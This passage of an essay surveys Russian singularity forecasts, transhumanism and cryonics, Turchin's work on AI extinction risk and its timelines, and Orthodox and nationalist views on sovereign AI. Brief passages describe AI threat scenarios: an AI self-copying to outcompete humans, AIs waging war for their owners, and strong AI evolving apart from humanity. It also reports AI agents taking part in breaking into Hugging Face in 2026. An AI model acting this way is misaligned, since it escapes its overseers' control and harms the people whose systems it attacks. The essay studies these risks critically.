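Panov's formula describes the same kind of growth, although it looks different. If each phase is 2.67 times shorter than the last, each takes up 1 − 1/2.67, or about 63%, of the time left before t*. The rate is therefore 1/0.63, or about 1.6, divided by the time left, compared with 1.9 divided by the time left in Korotayev's formula. Diakonoff could call the acceleration exponential and still expect a singularity because the phases shorten by a constant factor per phase, not per century.

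Panov and Korotayev fitted the same list and got end dates 23 years apart, so the date depends on both the method and the events. Korotayev is more impressed by how closely the two lists agree with each other and with the growth of world population up to the 1970s. He takes this as evidence of a real regularity in evolution, but critics object that the choice of events may account for much of the fit. One critic, his Russian colleague Dobrolyubov, doubts in *Global Society as Singularity and Point of Transition to the New Phase* (2019) that anyone can count the Cambrian explosion and the arrival of electricity as units of the same thing.

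### What comes after the acceleration

Taken literally, the curve for Panov's list implies almost two transitions a year by the start of 2026, each as important as the invention of farming. None of these authors expects that, and they all agree that the old pattern must give way to another. Panov wrote in 2005 that the world was already near the end of a four-billion-year cycle.

Korotayev thinks the turning point has already passed. He dates it to 1973, since world population growth began to fall behind the hyperbola in the early 1970s. To connect population with technology, he uses the American economist Michael Kremer's argument that if each person has about the same chance of inventing something, the rate of technological progress should be proportional to the number of people. In his 2020 slides, Korotayev finds a correlation of 0.997 between world population and the rate of transitions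 during the human part of Panov's list. He concludes that technology must also fall behind the hyperbola once population does. The apparent singularity is then an inflection point, after which the pace of evolution gradually slows.

Kremer's argument supports only part of this conclusion. For 1973, the curve for Panov's list gives one transition every 29 years. World population has roughly doubled since then, so the rate should have doubled too, to about one every 14 years. This is much slower than the nearly one a year that the hyperbola gives for 2025, but it is still an acceleration. On this argument, progress would slow only when population began to fall. The argument also depends on people doing all the inventing. If machines do research, the number of inventors no longer depends on the number of people. Korotayev also cites direct evidence of a technological slowdown, but nearly all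 of it dates from before 2020, so it cannot show how AI has affected the trend since then.

Korotayev has since made the slowdown part of a scheme for the whole history of the universe. HSE University summarises the scheme in its account of *Navigating Complexity in Big History*, a 2025 volume he edited with David LePoire and Leonid Grinin. He divides that history into three eons. In the first, from the Big Bang to the origin of life, new levels of organisation appeared more and more rarely, following a hyperbolic curve. In the second, up to the 1970s, they appeared more and more often, following the same kind of curve in reverse. The third has just begun, and he tentatively describes it as another slowdown, which he connects with the levelling-off of population and the limits of the planet. In a further collective volume, published in 2026, Korotayev proposes a division of human evolution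 into periods.

Leonid Grinin, Anton Grinin and Korotayev reached a different date by counting only changes in technology. Panov and colleagues report that the Grinins and Korotayev's curve covers the last 40,000 years, has an R² of 0.99 and ends in the early 22nd century. The Grinins and Korotayev divide history into four "production principles": hunting and gathering, farming, industry, and a scientific-cybernetic one that is still developing. Each begins with a few basic inventions, which then improve and spread rapidly. They therefore expect technology to speed up strongly after the 2030s and slow down only towards the end of the century. They think the ageing of the world's population will first drive this acceleration and later hold it back, which they call the "Japanese disease". Harper adds that they expect a more managed society to follow, one that no longer consumes for the sake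 of consuming.

Korotayev has thus published two forecasts that are hard to reconcile. If a long slowdown began in the 1970s, a powerful new acceleration after the 2030s would be surprising, but if only a temporary lull began then, it is poor evidence that the acceleration of the last four billion years has ended. The forecasts would be compatible if the new acceleration stayed well below the old hyperbola, but then the later date would need a basis other than a hyperbola fitted to past inventions.

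Other Russian calculations differ even more. Sergey Grinchenko put the singularity in 1981 and regards the time since as one of deceleration. Dobrolyubov counts only changes in the structure of human society, and his formula, T = −11214 + 1893n, gives a transition every 1,893 years, with no acceleration. The eighth falls in 3930 CE, when he expects a single global society to replace separate nations. Sergei Tsirel's forecast, as summarised by Panov and colleagues, concerns biology instead. He expects large-scale experiments in correcting the human genome in the 2030s and 2040s. Within a few decades of that, he expects new human subspecies to cause serious problems, including the question of whether democracy can work among genetically different people.

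### Panov's crisis of crises

In *Post-singular Evolution and Post-singular Civilizations*, Panov (2015) calls the singularity "a crisis of crises". Each transition in his list solves a crisis, so as the transitions get closer together, the crises do too. He takes the singularity to be a period covering roughly the first half of this century rather than a single day.

Panov considers what kind of civilisation the search for extraterrestrial intelligence might find. Humans have had radio for little more than a century, a tiny part of the Galaxy's history, so any civilisation that astronomers detect will almost certainly have passed through its own singularity long ago. To survive, Panov argues, it must have learned to deter aggression, limit its consumption, put the planet's interests above those of companies and states, and turn care for the environment into something like an instinct. He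 calls this change "humanisation", but allows that laws and punishments could bring it about as well as kindness.

Panov acknowledges that his argument shows what a civilisation would need to survive, not that people on Earth will achieve it. The signs of progress he cites are mixed. One is that engineers sterilise Mars probes to protect any microbes there, which is real restraint and costs money. Another is the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, but global emissions have risen a great deal since governments signed it.

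Panov expects science to have its own crisis. For a long time the number of scientists and publications doubled every 10 to 15 years, which could not last, since everyone on Earth would soon have been a scientist. Discoveries also become more expensive. If they become rarer, the public loses interest, governments cut funding, and discoveries become rarer still. Panov sees no good reason to think science is running out of things to find, but he fears that people may believe it is and make the decline worse. Messages from other civilisations could one day replace science as the main source of new knowledge, but that is a weak hope because nobody has received one. According to Harper's summary, by 2020 Panov also expected AI to take part in new ways of making discoveries.

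Panov and colleagues connect AI directly with the end of the acceleration. They describe the slow-down after the Big Bang and the speeding-up of life as two "arms" of evolution, and ask whether a third is about to begin. They define strong AI as a system that surpasses human intelligence in every respect. They reason that if people can build such a system, it should be able to develop itself, and could then evolve in complete isolation from humanity. If strong AI is impossible, or if it has no wish to separate, people and machines may form one combined system at a new level of evolution, which they think already seems to be happening. Their reasoning resembles Good's, but they do not consider the drive to acquire resources that Omohundro described.

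### Nazaretyan's fork

In *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, Nazaretyan (2017) argues that the century will end in one of three ways, which he describes in terms borrowed from the mathematics of complex systems. On a "simple attractor", civilisation breaks down and the Earth eventually becomes as lifeless as the Moon. On a "horizontal" one, society stays at about its present level of complexity, but he thought this would only delay its destruction by natural processes. On a "vertical" one, intelligence moves to a new stage and begins to influence the universe beyond the Earth. He thought earlier transitions could also have gone wrong, and that people are here to discuss them only because they went right on this planet.

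Nazaretyan wrote that the researchers had unanimously placed the singularity around the middle of the century. Korotayev points out that Snooks had calculated no date, Kurzweil had mistaken the curve for an exponential, and Panov's result was 2004. The mistake has little effect on Nazaretyan's main argument, because he thought the outcome depended on whether people's self-restraint grew as fast as their power, whatever the date.

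### The techno-humanitarian balance

According to Nazaretyan's hypothesis of techno-humanitarian balance, the more powerful a society's weapons and tools become, the better it must restrain its members to survive. He distinguishes internal stability, the ability to avoid disasters of a society's own making, from external stability, the ability to withstand droughts, invasions and other outside shocks. Internal stability rises with the quality of cultural restraint, R, and falls as technological power, T, grows, so in the simplest case it is R/T. External stability rises with T.

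Suppose a society has R = 10 and T = 10, so that its internal stability is 1. It then acquires weapons and machines that double T. It can now store more grain and fight off raiders more easily, but its internal stability has fallen to 0.5. R must rise to 20 to bring it back to 1. Until then, one reckless leader can do much more damage than before. In Nazaretyan's phrase, the society has become less "fool-proof". If R is much higher than T, the society is very stable but may stagnate, and Nazaretyan gives medieval China as an example. If T is very low, crude restraints are enough.

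He thought that R often falls just when it needs to rise. New power makes people feel they can do anything. They expect quick successes, want "small victorious wars" and look for weak enemies. Strong emotions make them see the world more simply and decide more rashly. The same can happen with tools that nobody uses as weapons, as when a society farms more and more intensively, ruins its soil and collapses.

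Nazaretyan traced the balance back to the first stone tools. Wolves need strong instincts against killing one another because their teeth are dangerous. Early hominids had weak natural weapons and correspondingly weak inhibitions, so when they learned to make choppers, they used them to break one another's skulls. He believed that most such groups wiped themselves out, and that the survivors were anxious and suggestible. Their fear that the dead would take revenge made them less willing to kill members of their own group. This explanation is ingenious, but damaged skulls are only evidence of violent deaths and can't show whether the survivors feared the dead.

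Because R and T have no units, the hypothesis is hard to test. If a society collapses, its defenders can always say that R was too low. Nazaretyan therefore proposed a measure that does not depend on them, the bloodshed ratio:

BR = K/P,

where K is the average number of killings per year over some period and P is the size of the population. Killings include deaths in war, political repression and everyday violence. If restraint has kept up with technology, the ratio should not rise as weapons improve, and Nazaretyan found that over the millennia it had fallen, though unevenly.

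Nazaretyan estimates that violence killed about 500,000 people a year from 2000 to 2010, when the world had almost seven billion people. That is about 7 deaths per 100,000 people per year. A hypothetical village of 1,000 people with only one killing every two years would have a rate of 50 per 100,000, about seven times as high. Nazaretyan also calculates that, relative to population, the 19th century was several times bloodier than the 20th. He cites Chinese historians who put the deaths from the Opium Wars and the Taiping Rebellion at 60 to 100 million.

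A falling ratio is good evidence against the idea that better weapons always mean more killing, but it is little help in judging the danger of a single catastrophe. A nuclear war that killed 700 million people in one year would raise the ratio to 10,000 per 100,000, about 1,400 times the level of 2000 to 2010, and no one could have foreseen it from the earlier figures.

The explanation by selection has a similar gap. When there were many separate societies, those that failed to restrain themselves could disappear while others survived. If a society that covers the whole planet fails, no others remain. Nazaretyan recognised this and proposed that selection operates among civilisations on different planets. In his view, many such civilisations may arise, but very few, perhaps only one, will learn enough self-control to survive their own technology. If so, the balance may fail this time even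 though it has always held on Earth. His argument also concerns human societies, and leaves open whether a machine that gained power would also gain restraint.

### Friend and foe

Nazaretyan called the first decade of this century the least violent on record, and for a while he hoped that films and computer games would satisfy people's appetite for conflict. He thought the situation had worsened since 2011. He blamed leaders who no longer considered the long-term consequences of their actions, and a new taste for small wars in several parts of the world, including the United States, where he thought victory in the Cold War had encouraged it. Dangerous technology was also becoming cheaper, and small groups were acquiring it outside government control. He had once agreed with the British astronomer Martin Rees that civilisation had an even chance of surviving the century, but by 2017 he thought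 this too optimistic.

Nazaretyan was most concerned with what gives people's lives meaning. He argued that for thousands of years people had found it mainly in religions and in political ideologies that resembled them, all of which divide the world into friends and foes. He thought this division had been useful, because a shared enemy held tribes, churches, nations and classes together and directed their violence outward. But once weapons can destroy everyone, violence against outsiders endangers the group too. He concluded that humanity has to outgrow these ideologies and find a form of solidarity that does not depend on having an enemy.

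He hoped that Big History could help, since it gives everyone the same past, going back to the Big Bang, without singling out a chosen people. According to Harper, he proposed a worldwide curriculum that would begin with a network of clubs and universities. But he also observed that whenever one creed had spread across a large region, its followers soon split into sects and found enemies among themselves. The curriculum could fail in the same way, since it too would have followers and opponents, and he did not explain why they would behave differently.

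Nazaretyan was not sure that the change was possible. He suspected that human minds, and perhaps even combined human-machine minds, may need the image of an enemy to hold together, and that people eventually tire of sport, art and games and want something "not for fun". If that is a fixed limit, technological power can grow indefinitely but restraint cannot, and every civilisation eventually destroys itself. He wrote that this would be the simplest explanation of why astronomers have never heard from another civilisation.

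## Post-Soviet transhumanists and researchers of human extinction

Nazaretyan doubted that people would learn enough restraint to survive their own technology. The transhumanists who organised in Moscow in the 2000s mostly expected technology to save them, first of all from death. One of them, Alexey Turchin, became more interested in how it might cause human extinction. He engaged directly with the English-language debate about AI, which few of the Big Historians had done.

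### Cryonics and the Russian Transhumanist Movement

In the early 2000s a group of enthusiasts in Moscow held regular seminars on life extension. The same circle produced the Russian Transhumanist Movement and KrioRus, a company that freezes the dead in the hope that future medicine will revive them. In ForkLog's *Inside Russia's cryonics industry*, a 2026 interview, the company's head, Valeria Pride, recalls that eight people started it in 2006 because American services were too expensive and too far away. They were already looking after the brain of a woman called Lidia Ivanovna. According to The Moscow Times' *Frozen brains awaiting their resurrection day*, she willed it to her grandson after he told her about a cryonics institute in Michigan. She died too suddenly for anyone to send her body there, so the institute sent Danila Medvedev, its 25-year-old Russian representative and a future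 founder of KrioRus, to help the grandson.

KrioRus starts work only after a doctor has pronounced death, because freezing a living person would count as euthanasia, which Russian law forbids. Its staff cool the body, wash out the blood and replace it with chemicals that set like glass, because ordinary ice would tear the cells. They lower the temperature to −196°C over ten days. Up to ten patients share a vessel of liquid nitrogen, head down, so that their brains would stay cold longest if the nitrogen ran low. Pride puts the number of frozen people at 106, compared with 51 in an older profile, Lifeboat Foundation's *Valerija Udalova (Pride)*. Freezing a whole body costs about 3.8 million roubles and a brain 1.8 million.

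Pride argues that a dying person cannot wait for the next century's medicine, and that burial or cremation is certain to destroy the brain. She notes that scientists have frozen and revived a rat's kidney. But a human brain weighs about a thousand times as much, and large organs are much harder to cool and warm evenly. Revival also requires that the brain keep whatever its memories depend on, that the company survive, that the technology arrive, and that somebody be willing to pay. If each of these four conditions had an independent 50% chance of being met, the patient's chance would be one in sixteen.

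Pride cites Fedorov's duty to resurrect everyone, and thinks even dictators deserve a second chance. But KrioRus can do nothing for the billions who died before it opened, and Fedorov had objected to medicine that saved only the living. The company followed an American model. Rushkoff (2017), in *The Russians aren't coming to Silicon Valley, they're already here*, claims that American transhumanism came from the cosmists, through meetings at the Esalen Institute in California in the 1980s. He relies on conversations with people who were there and cites no documents. According to The Conversation's *Russian cosmism*, conservatives at the Izborsky Club regard cosmism and transhumanism as opposites.

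The movement depended on very few people. *Russian Transhumanist Movement*, a hostile and anonymous wiki article, complains that Medvedev and Pride ran it without democratic procedures. *Dr. Danila Medvedev*, a promotional biography published by the Lifeboat Foundation, says that thanks to him "even Patriarch Kirill now understands what transhumanism is". The founders of KrioRus later fell out, and Pride says she is now its sole owner.

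### Itskov's four avatars

The internet publisher Dmitry Itskov had more money and a firmer timetable. He founded the 2045 Initiative in February 2011 to move human minds into artificial bodies, and the next year he wrote to the people on the Forbes rich list asking them to take part. Danaylov (2012) reports in *2045* that more than 50 scientists attended the first congress, in Moscow in February 2012. The second met in New York in June 2013, by which time Itskov had spent about $3 million promoting the idea, according to The Moscow Times' *Tycoon Wants to Move Mind to Machine* (2013).

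| Stage | Date | Itskov's aim | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avatar A | 2020 | A person controls a robot body by thought | A few people with brain implants have moved robotic arms and felt touch through them |
| Avatar B | 2025 | Surgeons move a living brain into a life-support system, perhaps a robot | Nobody has done it |
| Avatar C | 2035 | A mind moves into a computer | Nobody knows how |
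| Avatar D | 2045 | An artificial brain controls a body made of light | Nobody knows how |

Prototypes of the first stage existed when Itskov announced it, and UPI (2013) reported that the initiative considered that stage already under way. The later stages do not follow from it, since a surgeon who kept a brain alive in a robot would learn little about how to copy a mind into a computer. Glushkov and Dobrov had asked their experts to name the discoveries each advance depended on, but Itskov mostly supplied dates. The geneticist George Church complained that many of the dots in the plan were unconnected. Armstrong, an Oxford researcher on AI risk, made the same point in *The ethics of brain transplants and immortality*, writing that Itskov hoped to upload human minds "somehow". In New York, the audience waited for a robotic copy of Itskov's head, which never appeared, according to Robohub's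 *Dreaming of robot avitars*.

Itskov also wanted governments and the United Nations to work towards a common goal for human evolution. Peter Diamandis, an American space entrepreneur, told the congress that change was too fast for any existing government to handle, and preferred to leave it to the market. Neither explained who would stop a project that turned out to be dangerous.

### Turchin's catalogue of catastrophes

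Turchin began by translating papers by Bostrom and Yudkowsky into Russian, including Yudkowsky's on AI as a positive and negative factor in global risk. He then wrote his own survey of the risks of human extinction in the 21st century, *Structure of the global catastrophe* (Turchin, 2008). Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford listed the book among its publications.

Turchin's method was to collect every possible way for humanity to die out, including very unlikely ones. In *A map typology of human extinction risks*, he remembers showing the manuscript to a geologist, who brought up a proposal to send instruments to the Earth's core inside at least 60,000 tons of molten iron, which would melt its way down. Another author had warned that the iron would leave a channel of molten rock behind it, through which the pressure in the core might force material upwards. Nobody is likely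 to build such a probe, but the example shows why Turchin wanted a list, since people who study only the best-known dangers will miss the others.

Turchin later did the same for AI, with the American engineer David Denkenberger. Their *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* argues that different catastrophes dominate at different levels of machine intelligence. The examples below come from Turchin's 2021 paper on dangerous AI before 2030.

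| Level of AI | Possible catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Narrow systems | A computer virus makes self-driving cars hit people and planes crash into nuclear power stations |
| Roughly human | An AI copies itself billions of times and builds an economy that outcompetes the human one |
| Somewhat superhuman | Two AIs fight a war on behalf of their owners |

In the last case, both systems may be perfectly aligned. Each does what its owner wants, and people die because the owners want to defeat each other. Solving the alignment problem would not prevent this, although it would remove other dangers.

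Turchin also asks how intelligent a machine would have to be to kill everyone. Yudkowsky had assumed that this required a superintelligence with very advanced technology. Turchin replies that the task gets easier as people build better tools, especially in biology, while machines become more capable. If a machine is a thousand times too weak for the task and its ability doubles every year, it will catch up in ten years. If the difficulty also halves every four years, it will catch up in eight. The two trends are real, but nobody has a unit for measuring either, so the argument suggests that the danger is growing but can't predict when a machine will be able to kill everyone.

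### Judging AI by its earliest plausible date

Turchin turned to other evidence to estimate dates. Surveys of experts usually report a median, the year by which they think human-level AI is as likely as not. Turchin thinks this is the wrong number to use for safety. People who use a weak bridge need to know how soon it might collapse, not the average of the engineers' guesses. If researchers plan to finish their safety work by the median date, and the forecasts are right, they have an even chance of being too late. He therefore looks for the year by which the probability reaches a small threshold, which he sets at 5% in one place and 10% in another.

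He first argued this in 2018. Reviewers at the journal *Futures* asked him to remove the dates in case they encouraged states to pursue AI. He restored them in 2021, when states were already pursuing it.

The simplest evidence comes from polls. In a large survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median date for human-level AI was about 2061, but the estimates implied a probability that rose by about 1.25 percentage points a year from 2018, reaching 5% by 2022 and 15% by 2030. Turchin admits that one could dismiss the figures for early dates as noise, but thinks it safer to take them at face value.

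His evidence from computing is more detailed. OpenAI had found that the computing power used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.5 months from 2012, a 300,000-fold increase in under six years. Estimates of the brain's computing power range from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ operations a second. Turchin takes 10¹⁶ as a cautious figure, which the fastest supercomputers had already passed. He also quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who thought that human-level performance might take 2.2 million times the computing power used for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. That is about 21 doublings, or six years at the growth rate of the time. But Turchin notes that this much computing would have cost over a trillion dollars, and that the expense could delay human-level performance until the 2030s.

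Turchin's third approach uses the Big History curves. Panov's fit ended in 2004, so Turchin added transitions in 1991, for the end of the Cold War and the internet, and 2012, for neural networks. These are 21 years apart. If each phase is 2.67 times shorter than the one before, the remaining phases add up to 21/(2.67 − 1), or 12.6 years, and the series ends in mid-2024. He compares this with dates of 2026, 2030 and 2036 from other authors.

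The last strand is anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from the time at which an observer happens to exist. Someone who arrives at a random moment in a process has an even chance of being in its second half, with less time ahead than behind. Turchin dates AI research from 1951. By 2018 it had lasted 67 years, which gives an even chance of success by 2085. However, the number of people who think about such questions has grown greatly. If it doubles every five to ten years until the end, half of all those who ever ask will do so in the last doubling period. A random member of the group in 2018 therefore had an even chance of being within five to ten years of the end, though Turchin calls this "just a speculation".

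### Whether the strands are independent

Agreement between four methods is strong evidence only if they could have disagreed. Suppose each had a one-in-three chance of giving a date around 2030 by luck. All four would do so one time in 81 if they were independent, but one time in three if they all depended on the same trend.

Turchin concedes that his methods are "not completely independent", because experts who answer polls have seen the same progress as everyone else. The methods also overlap because he added the neural-network boom to Panov's list as a transition, so the curve now contains some of the evidence it is supposed to confirm. The same boom attracted many of the new researchers he counts in the anthropic argument.

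The methods also agree partly because he takes an early percentile from the polls and a low estimate of the brain's computing power, but the central date from the curves. The central date from the polls is about thirty years later than the one from the curves. His table of hyperbolic forecasts also includes Vinge's date, which was a personal judgement not based on a curve. Korotayev, whose curves end at about the same time, expects a slowdown to follow.

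The curve's end date also changes easily. Adding the release of ChatGPT in 2022 as the next transition makes the last gap ten years and shifts the end to 2028. The anthropic date depends on when the calculation is made, so a calculation made in 2026 gives a date eight years later than one made in 2018. This calculation also assumes that growth stops because AI arrives or the world ends, but people might lose interest in the question instead.

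Turchin's practical conclusion doesn't depend on the agreement, because the polls alone give a 15% chance by 2030, well above his threshold. He thought there was no time to perfect a theory of safe AI, and that states would never accept a ban because they see AI as a weapon. He suggested concentrating research in a UN laboratory similar to CERN, the international physics centre. But states that refuse a ban for that reason are also unlikely to hand AI over to the UN.

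### The forecast in late 2026

The curves have predicted poorly. Turchin's extension of Panov's series ended in 2024. In the best-known forecast in his table, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues predicted in 1960 that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The population that day was a little over eight billion.

The evidence from computing has held up far better. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Turchin expected AI to advance first through "self-improving organisations", companies that use their software to design better software with people still involved. In November 2026 the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, most likely because AI was helping with the research. Turchin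 was less successful in predicting the route, since he thought self-driving cars would lead most directly to general AI, but language models got there first.

His definition of dangerous AI covers systems that can act on their own and win most conflicts with people, and systems that make it much easier to build weapons of mass destruction. There are signs of the first kind. METR found that about 700 OpenAI agents took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July 2026, but people discovered and investigated the attack. As for weapons, a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, published in February 2026, found that models from mid-2025 did not significantly help novices complete a core set of biology laboratory tasks, though later models are much stronger. Forecasts of dangerous AI before 2030 are much more ordinary now than in 2018, when most surveys put human-level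 AI around the middle of the century. A forecast of 10% would not be proved wrong if no dangerous AI appeared by 2030.

### Models of the dead

Turchin has recently returned to the subject of immortality. In *Sideloading*, Turchin and Sitelew (2024) describe how to imitate a living person by giving a language model a book-length list of facts about the person and correcting it with their help. They call this the only technology for immortality that actually works, which is true only if a good imitation counts as survival. Turchin lists AI safety research among the uses of sideloading.

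In *Recreation of EA pioneer Igor Kiriluk* (2026), he applies the method to Kiriluk, a friend who died in 2022 and whose brain is at KrioRus. Kiriluk's mother and friends supplied about 4,000 pages of messages, papers and memories. A program built with Anthropic's Claude Code runs more than 25 steps for each reply. It imitates moods and illnesses, places Kiriluk in a virtual garden and, at his mother's request, gives him a cat. It also forgets things and keeps returning to his unfinished dissertation.

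Pride talks to the program and considers it "a full-fledged personality" with emotions. Turchin is more careful. A reader objected that a language model may learn a shortcut for producing the words of someone in pain without feeling pain, much as a novelist can describe grief without feeling it. Turchin agreed that the model's reports of its feelings are not evidence that it has them. He thinks the feeling comes from the living person in the conversation.

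### The Russian-language community after 2022

Kiriluk had organised the first Moscow meetup of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good and counts AI risk among its main causes. EA Russia's *Plans and Goals* describes a group in Moscow and Saint Petersburg in October 2018. Five to seven people organised most of its activities, and outreach on AI safety was a high priority. Many more people read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel in which Yudkowsky teaches his way of reasoning. Mikhail Samin's crowdfunding campaign, which he calls the most funded in Russian history, paid for 21,000 printed copies.

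Turchin tried to keep the two sides informed about each other. He started a newsletter with *Russian x-risks newsletter summer 2019* (2019), reasoning that good policies in the West may not help if a catastrophe begins somewhere else. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, he wrote in *Russian x-risk newsletter March 2022 update* (2022) that international cooperation with Russia had almost stopped. He added that export limits would at least keep new supercomputers out of the country, lowering the risk that Russia would build an unfriendly AI. This was a reasonable point about training large models, but people in Russia can still download models trained elsewhere.

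The start of the war drove tens of thousands of Russians abroad, including scholars and scientists, according to a Kennan Institute blog. Samin, a former political activist, was living in Tel Aviv and expected the authorities to jail him if he went back. Others hesitated to leave. In the February 2024 forum discussion *Weighing reputational and moral consequences of leaving*, one commenter warned that any technology company based in Russia could meet the same distrust abroad as the security firm Kaspersky. Another doubted that staying would much harm a researcher's chances of a Western grant.

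The Russian-speaking EA community is now an online group with members in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Armenia and other countries. Moscow still has its own centre, the Monoid AI Safety Hub. According to its *Announcement technical AI safety evals course*, the hub planned to teach 100 to 150 people between March and June 2026, free of charge and in Russian, how to test AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour. It was the organisers' seventh course on AI safety. Students could attend online, so some of them probably lived outside Russia. Enrolment measures interest in the subject, and the number of people who work on AI safety full time is certainly much smaller.

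## Technology under national and religious authority

The Russian transhumanists borrowed a good deal from America, including cryonics and much of the debate about AI. Russian conservatives think such borrowing is dangerous. The best known are the Izborsky Club's writers, including the philosopher Alexander Dugin, and Patriarch Kirill, the head of the Russian Orthodox Church. They disagree about how much to welcome new machines, but all want Russia to decide what the machines are for.

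### Why a country might want its own AI

Conservative writers base their case on national survival. A country that depends on its rivals for advanced machines can lose access to those machines when it needs them most, as Russia found in 2022, when Western governments restricted exports of advanced chips. Most of these writers therefore want more technology, provided that Russians control it.

The next step in the argument concerns values, and it applies to AI more than to most machines. A lathe works the same way in every country, but a language model learns from texts that people have written, and its developers then train it to prefer some answers to others. If a schoolgirl asks a model whether she should have children and it answers that only she can decide, that answer presupposes that her own wishes settle the matter, which many religious people deny. Any other answer would also favor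 one view over another. If a country's pupils consult foreign companies' models every day, foreigners will be teaching them what the purpose of human life is.

Kirill made a similar argument to the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, on 30 January 2025. He said that nearly all the large Western AI programs promoted political correctness and so were not neutral about values. He concluded that Russian AI must be as sovereign as the Russian state and Russian culture.

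English-speaking researchers could accept much of this, since somebody has to choose which intentions an aligned system serves. But a model trained under a Russian ministry would also favor one side, and Russians who disagree with the ministry could make the same complaint about it that Kirill makes about Western companies. Their complaint might be stronger, since a foreign company is easier to avoid than one's own government.

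Kirill's view that AI arrives with values built in also conflicts with the official idea that Russia is a "state-civilisation", which can adopt modern technology without Western political values. *From Conservative to Technological Modernization in Russia* (Shcherbak, 2026) examines this idea. Both views could be right if the values come from the training and not from the chips or the mathematics. Russian engineers could then use the same methods with different texts and instructions, so Russia would need the ability to train models but not a different kind of technology.

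### The Izborsky Club's "technocratic traditionalism"

The Club's ideas began as a reply to American sociologists such as Talcott Parsons and Daniel Bell, who in the 1950s and 1960s expected science and industry to make the Soviet Union more like the West. Soviet reformers welcomed this forecast because it justified cooperation. The political scientist Juliette Faure, who interviewed members of the Club in Russia between 2017 and 2019, describes a group of nationalists who wanted industry without becoming more like the West. Rindzevičiūtė claims that systems analysis liberalised Soviet rule from within, which is what these nationalists feared.

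Their leading figure was the journalist and novelist Alexander Prokhanov (born 1938). In the 1970s, according to Faure's *A Russian version of reactionary modernism*, Prokhanov tried to create a literature that joined technology with spirituality. Most other conservatives of the time did not share his enthusiasm for machines, but it is now common among conservatives. A younger member, Vitaly Averianov, turned this combination of technology and spirituality into a doctrine called "dynamic conservatism". The *Russian Doctrine*, a programme that Averianov promoted, called for "a centaur of Orthodoxy and innovative economy" (quoted by Shcherbak).

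Prokhanov became president of the Izborsky Club, which has about 50 members, among them academics, clerics, businessmen and former officers. In November 2020 the club's journal devoted an issue to the contrast between cosmism and transhumanism. According to Faure's summary in The Conversation, the issue traces transhumanism to a Western belief in progress that aims to free the individual from human nature, in the end by joining people to machines. It presents cosmism as a quest to make humanity more spiritual, guided by a literal reading of the Bible's promise of resurrection. It also rejects the kind of conservatism or environmentalism that fears technology as such, and calls its own position "technocratic traditionalism".

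This doctrine lets the Club claim both Russia's religious past and its Soviet past, which most Russians regard as opposed. The Bolsheviks shot priests and closed churches, but they built the factories and rockets that the Club admires. If the industry served the same purpose as the faith, Russians need not choose between them. Prokhanov calls this "Cosmism-Leninism" and says that Lenin's plans for industry grew out of the cosmists' teaching. His account is poor history, since the Soviet authorities banned Fedorov's writings and shot one of his followers. The Club wants an authoritarian state to direct a collectivist economy, as Stalin's did, and to concentrate on space, the deep sea, the Arctic and research on improving human capacities.

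The last item is awkward for the Club, because transhumanists also want to improve human capacities. A drug that sharpened a pilot's memory would work the same way whoever paid for it. The Club could reply that the purpose differs, since its research would serve the nation and the soul, while a Californian customer buys an improvement for himself. That reply is coherent, but the Club could then no longer claim that transhumanism is wrong because it alters human nature. The Club also uses the word "transhumanism" very loosely. According to Faure, its members apply it to feminism, globalisation and sustainable development.

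Scholars outside the Club make related arguments against transhumanism. In *Technotronic Man*, Ableev and Kuzminskaya (2026) call it a dead end for human development and look to the cosmists for an alternative. In the journal of the Church's academy in St Petersburg, A. A. Lagunov (2023) calls transhumanism a quasi-religion but denies that it is the heir of the humanist tradition. If Lagunov is right, the West's older ideas about human dignity do not lead to the cyborg, and some of them might be useful in arguing against it.

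### What Patriarch Kirill has said about AI

The Church has no official dogma on AI, as OrthoChristian's *Orthodox Attitude Toward AI* acknowledges, so Kirill's speeches are the best guide to its position. At first he worried mainly about surveillance. In January 2019 he told state television that data about people's location, interests and fears would let outsiders control them. The Moscow Times (2019) quotes him as calling "control from a single point" a harbinger of the Antichrist.

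In his 2025 speech to the Duma, Kirill went further and asked legislators to limit how far AI may contribute to court rulings. He argued that a judge can weigh many particular circumstances and follow a moral imperative, while an algorithm has no soul. He also asked for rules on deepfakes, which even forensic experts cannot always detect, and for a system to check that what the media publish is true. Limiting AI in court would protect defendants, but the checking system would give whoever ran it the power to decide what is true, and Kirill did not say how anyone could challenge its decisions.

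He also worried about culture. Programs learn from what people have made, then increasingly from what programs have made, and he feared that the human originals would become inaccessible, like buried layers in an archaeological dig. He did not want to reject AI, but he wanted the state and society to place it under very strict *kontrol'*, a word that can mean inspection rather than command.

Kirill objects to human-like machines more for the roles they take over than for their appearance. At a student forum in Moscow, a robot designed for the International Space Station held out its hand to him, and he did not take it. According to The Moscow Times, he explained that a robot can pass on information but "cannot mentor a person into maturity". On 25 June 2025 he conceded to the Supreme Church Council that talking to a machine can be quicker than talking to a person, and sometimes richer in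 meaning, and that people already use AI as a psychologist. But he argued that if people stop dealing with one another, they will lose the ability to love, forgive and feel compassion. He said they will then be unable to tell good from evil, and will accept the Antichrist as a great leader.

Readers can take the first part of this argument seriously without believing in the Antichrist. Forgiveness requires someone who has done wrong and can be sorry, so a patient program gives its user little practice in it. The argument is weak where it moves from less practice to none. Hermits and lighthouse keepers have lived with very little company without losing their moral sense, and a lonely person may use a chatbot to prepare for a hard conversation with a relative. According to Orthodoxia News Agency, Kirill made a similar argument about schools in January 2026, saying that the unchecked spread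 of AI could weaken pupils' natural intelligence, a claim that researchers can at least test.

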